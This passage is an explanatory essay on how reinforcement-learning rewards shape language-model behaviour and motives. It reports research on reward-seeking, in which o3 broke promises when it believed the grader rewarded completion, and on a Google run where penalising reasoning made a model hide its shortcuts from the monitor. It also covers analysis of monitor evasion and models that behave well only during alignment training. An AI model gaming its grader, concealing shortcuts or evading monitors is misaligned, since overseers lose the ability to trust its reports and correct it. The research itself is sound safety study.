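The coefficient changes whenever $\bar R$ does, so no fixed reward would produce it, but each sample still receives only one.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues work out what a goal has to be like for Sutton's claim to hold, without confirming or refuting the claim. They start from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which preferences amount to maximising an average, and add one of their own. One standard condition is that mixing two equally good options can't produce something better than either. A developer violates it if they think that always helping renters and always helping owners are equally bad, but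 that an even mixture is better. Another condition is that any two options can be ranked or declared equal, and a cleverer update rule doesn't help when preferences fail to meet it.

### Incomparable answers, divided judges and later changes of mind

Suppose a judge reads two condolence letters, one warm and one candid, and finds neither better. The judge then improves the warm letter by fixing a clumsy phrase, but still doesn't think it better than the candid one. This means the original letters weren't equally good in the judge's view, even though neither was better. No assignment of single numbers can represent that view. If the original letters had different rewards, one would rank above the other, and if they had equal rewards, the improved letter would rank above the candid one.

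*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject both incomparability and incommensurability. The letters are an example of incomparability, while values are incommensurable when no amount of one makes up for a loss of another. Training needs a coefficient for each letter, and the update is the same whether a tie means "equally good" or "I can't compare them". If the rewards are tied, improving one phrase in a warm letter could push the policy towards writing only warm letters. A method that takes only steps that improve every objective avoids setting an exchange rate, but where it stops depends on where it started. The policy has to write something in any case, but the information that the choice was open is lost, and a good adviser might have passed that on to the user.

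Averaging judges' scores hides their disagreement. If five judges give an answer 1 and five give it 0, its reward is 0.5, the same as if all ten had given it 0.5. Similarly, when people split evenly between two answers, a reward model trained on their comparisons learns a reward difference of zero, whether everyone was indifferent or each half felt strongly. Adding more judges makes the average more precise but doesn't recover the disagreement.

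Averaging can also hide a minority's preferences. If 60% of users approve of one answer and 40% approve of another, and the reward is the share who approve, the policy earns the highest average reward by always giving the first answer. The developer could subtract a penalty for disagreement, which steers the policy towards uncontroversial answers, or keep a separate average for each group and adjust the weights as before. Both remedies require individual verdicts, so the developer must apply them before averaging across all users.

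A trained policy also fixes one trade-off for its users. If it learned with equal weights on brevity and completeness, nobody can recover from it the policy that weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would have produced. The developer can avoid this by putting the weights in the prompt. Training then draws a new list $w$ each time, rewards the answer with $\sum_k w_k r_k$, and produces a policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, w)$ that a user can adjust, much as Luo and colleagues' policy responds to the feedback a user requests. Each sample still has one advantage, however, and users can get only what some weighted sum would choose. A renter and an owner could try every setting without getting the compromise, and no setting covers an objective that someone thinks of after training.

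### The same score for different reasons

Suppose the policy reasons in writing before it answers, and two samples tell the reader to open a window. One gives this advice because bleach fumes could hurt someone, the other because a judge will probably check for a safety warning. The judge sees two identical answers and gives them the same reward. Training then applies the same multiplier to make each sample's reasoning more likely.

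More numbers would not solve this, because the judge cannot see the reason behind an answer even before any scores are combined. A policy that predicted the judge's marks well would do equally well on ten criteria, and written critiques of the two answers would also be identical.

The covariance rule from Lu and Jiang shows when such a difference matters. If a share $f$ of samples has some trait, a small idealised step of size $\eta$ changes that share by about

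$$\eta\, f(1-f)\,\big(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the bracket contains the average rewards with and without the trait. Two motives that always earn the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. If one earns slightly more, it spreads.

Real gradient steps also favour behaviours that are already common. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour present in a share $f$ of GRPO samples, with average advantage $\bar A$, gains log-weight in proportion to $f\bar A$ per batch. Suppose 45% of samples give safe advice out of concern for the reader, 15% give it to satisfy the judge, and 40% give unsafe advice. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the advantages are +0.4, +0.4 and −0.6, and the log-weights change by 0.18, 0.06 and −0.24 times the step size. With a step size of 1, the odds of concern for the reader over satisfying the judge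 rise from 3 to about 3.4. If the first two shares were swapped, satisfying the judge would pull ahead just as fast. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue for paying attention to what a model is like before reinforcement learning begins.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to satisfy whatever grades the work, over habits that suit only one kind of task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training can likewise make such reasoning dominant, even when it starts out very rare.

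### Does training teach models to follow the grader?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, meaning how much the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers made the two conflict. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

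Researchers compared versions of o3 from early and late in one reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They gave each version coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
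|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. The model could keep its promises, but whether it did depended largely on what it thought would earn a reward.

In 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during training, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model hadn't simply become more suggestible. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

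The result doesn't seem to hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The o3 experiment also can't show how strongly a released model would follow its grader, because the o3 versions had no safety training.

### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

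Having the judge read a model's written reasons and penalise bad ones is an obvious remedy, but one that can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The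 number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the judge could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

The policy gradient explains the outcome without assuming any intention to deceive. Suppose honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 and shortcuts 0.9, with a penalty of 0.5 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut. A shortcut then earns 0.4 if the model mentions it and 0.9 if it doesn't. Unmentioned shortcuts get the largest advantage, and sampling more of them makes training favour silence more reliably. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

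*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the general case, in which a monitor catches only some violations. With the same numbers, breaking a rule raises expected reward whenever the chance of detection times the penalty is less than 0.3. A better monitor raises the expected penalty, but further training can make the policy better at evading the monitor. Baum argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning even when no judge reads the reasoning, because reinforcing a violation that raises reward also reinforces the arguments that led to it.

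### Can other training supply the reasons?

The reward doesn't have to teach reasons, because developers can teach them in other ways. Anthropic trains its models with *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which explains why they should act in certain ways and replaces an earlier list of standalone principles. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. When a model learns to predict an explanation, the words determine the direction of the update, as in critique prediction, so the explanation avoids the bottleneck.

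These statements describe what the companies are trying to do but aren't evidence that it works. Some evidence from elsewhere is encouraging. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites industry findings that most behaviours relevant to safety are already in place after supervised training, and found that the model's behaviour at that stage predicted its later behaviour. If reinforcement learning strengthens motives that are already common, making good ones common early should help. But the report also found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how often these behaviours occurred. Its predictions improved when they accounted for both how common a behaviour was and how much reward it earned.

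More direct evidence comes from an OpenAI study by Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026), which used realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the study's main results with GPT-OSS-20B in 100 steps of GRPO. The model improved in areas it hadn't been trained on and on separate alignment benchmarks, and it was harder to persuade to adopt a harmful persona. Results with two other models were much weaker, which the paper attributes mainly to the quality of its training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

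This experiment used one advantage per sample, so a single number can evidently reinforce broad good behaviour if the developer chooses the situations well. Whether it also changes the reasons for that behaviour is a separate question. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges developers to distinguish training that changes a model's actions from training that changes its motivations, and doubts that anyone can yet predict changes in motivation well. Baum warns that a model could learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training if it can tell that training from ordinary tasks. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward in alignment training too, so the algorithm has nothing to correct.
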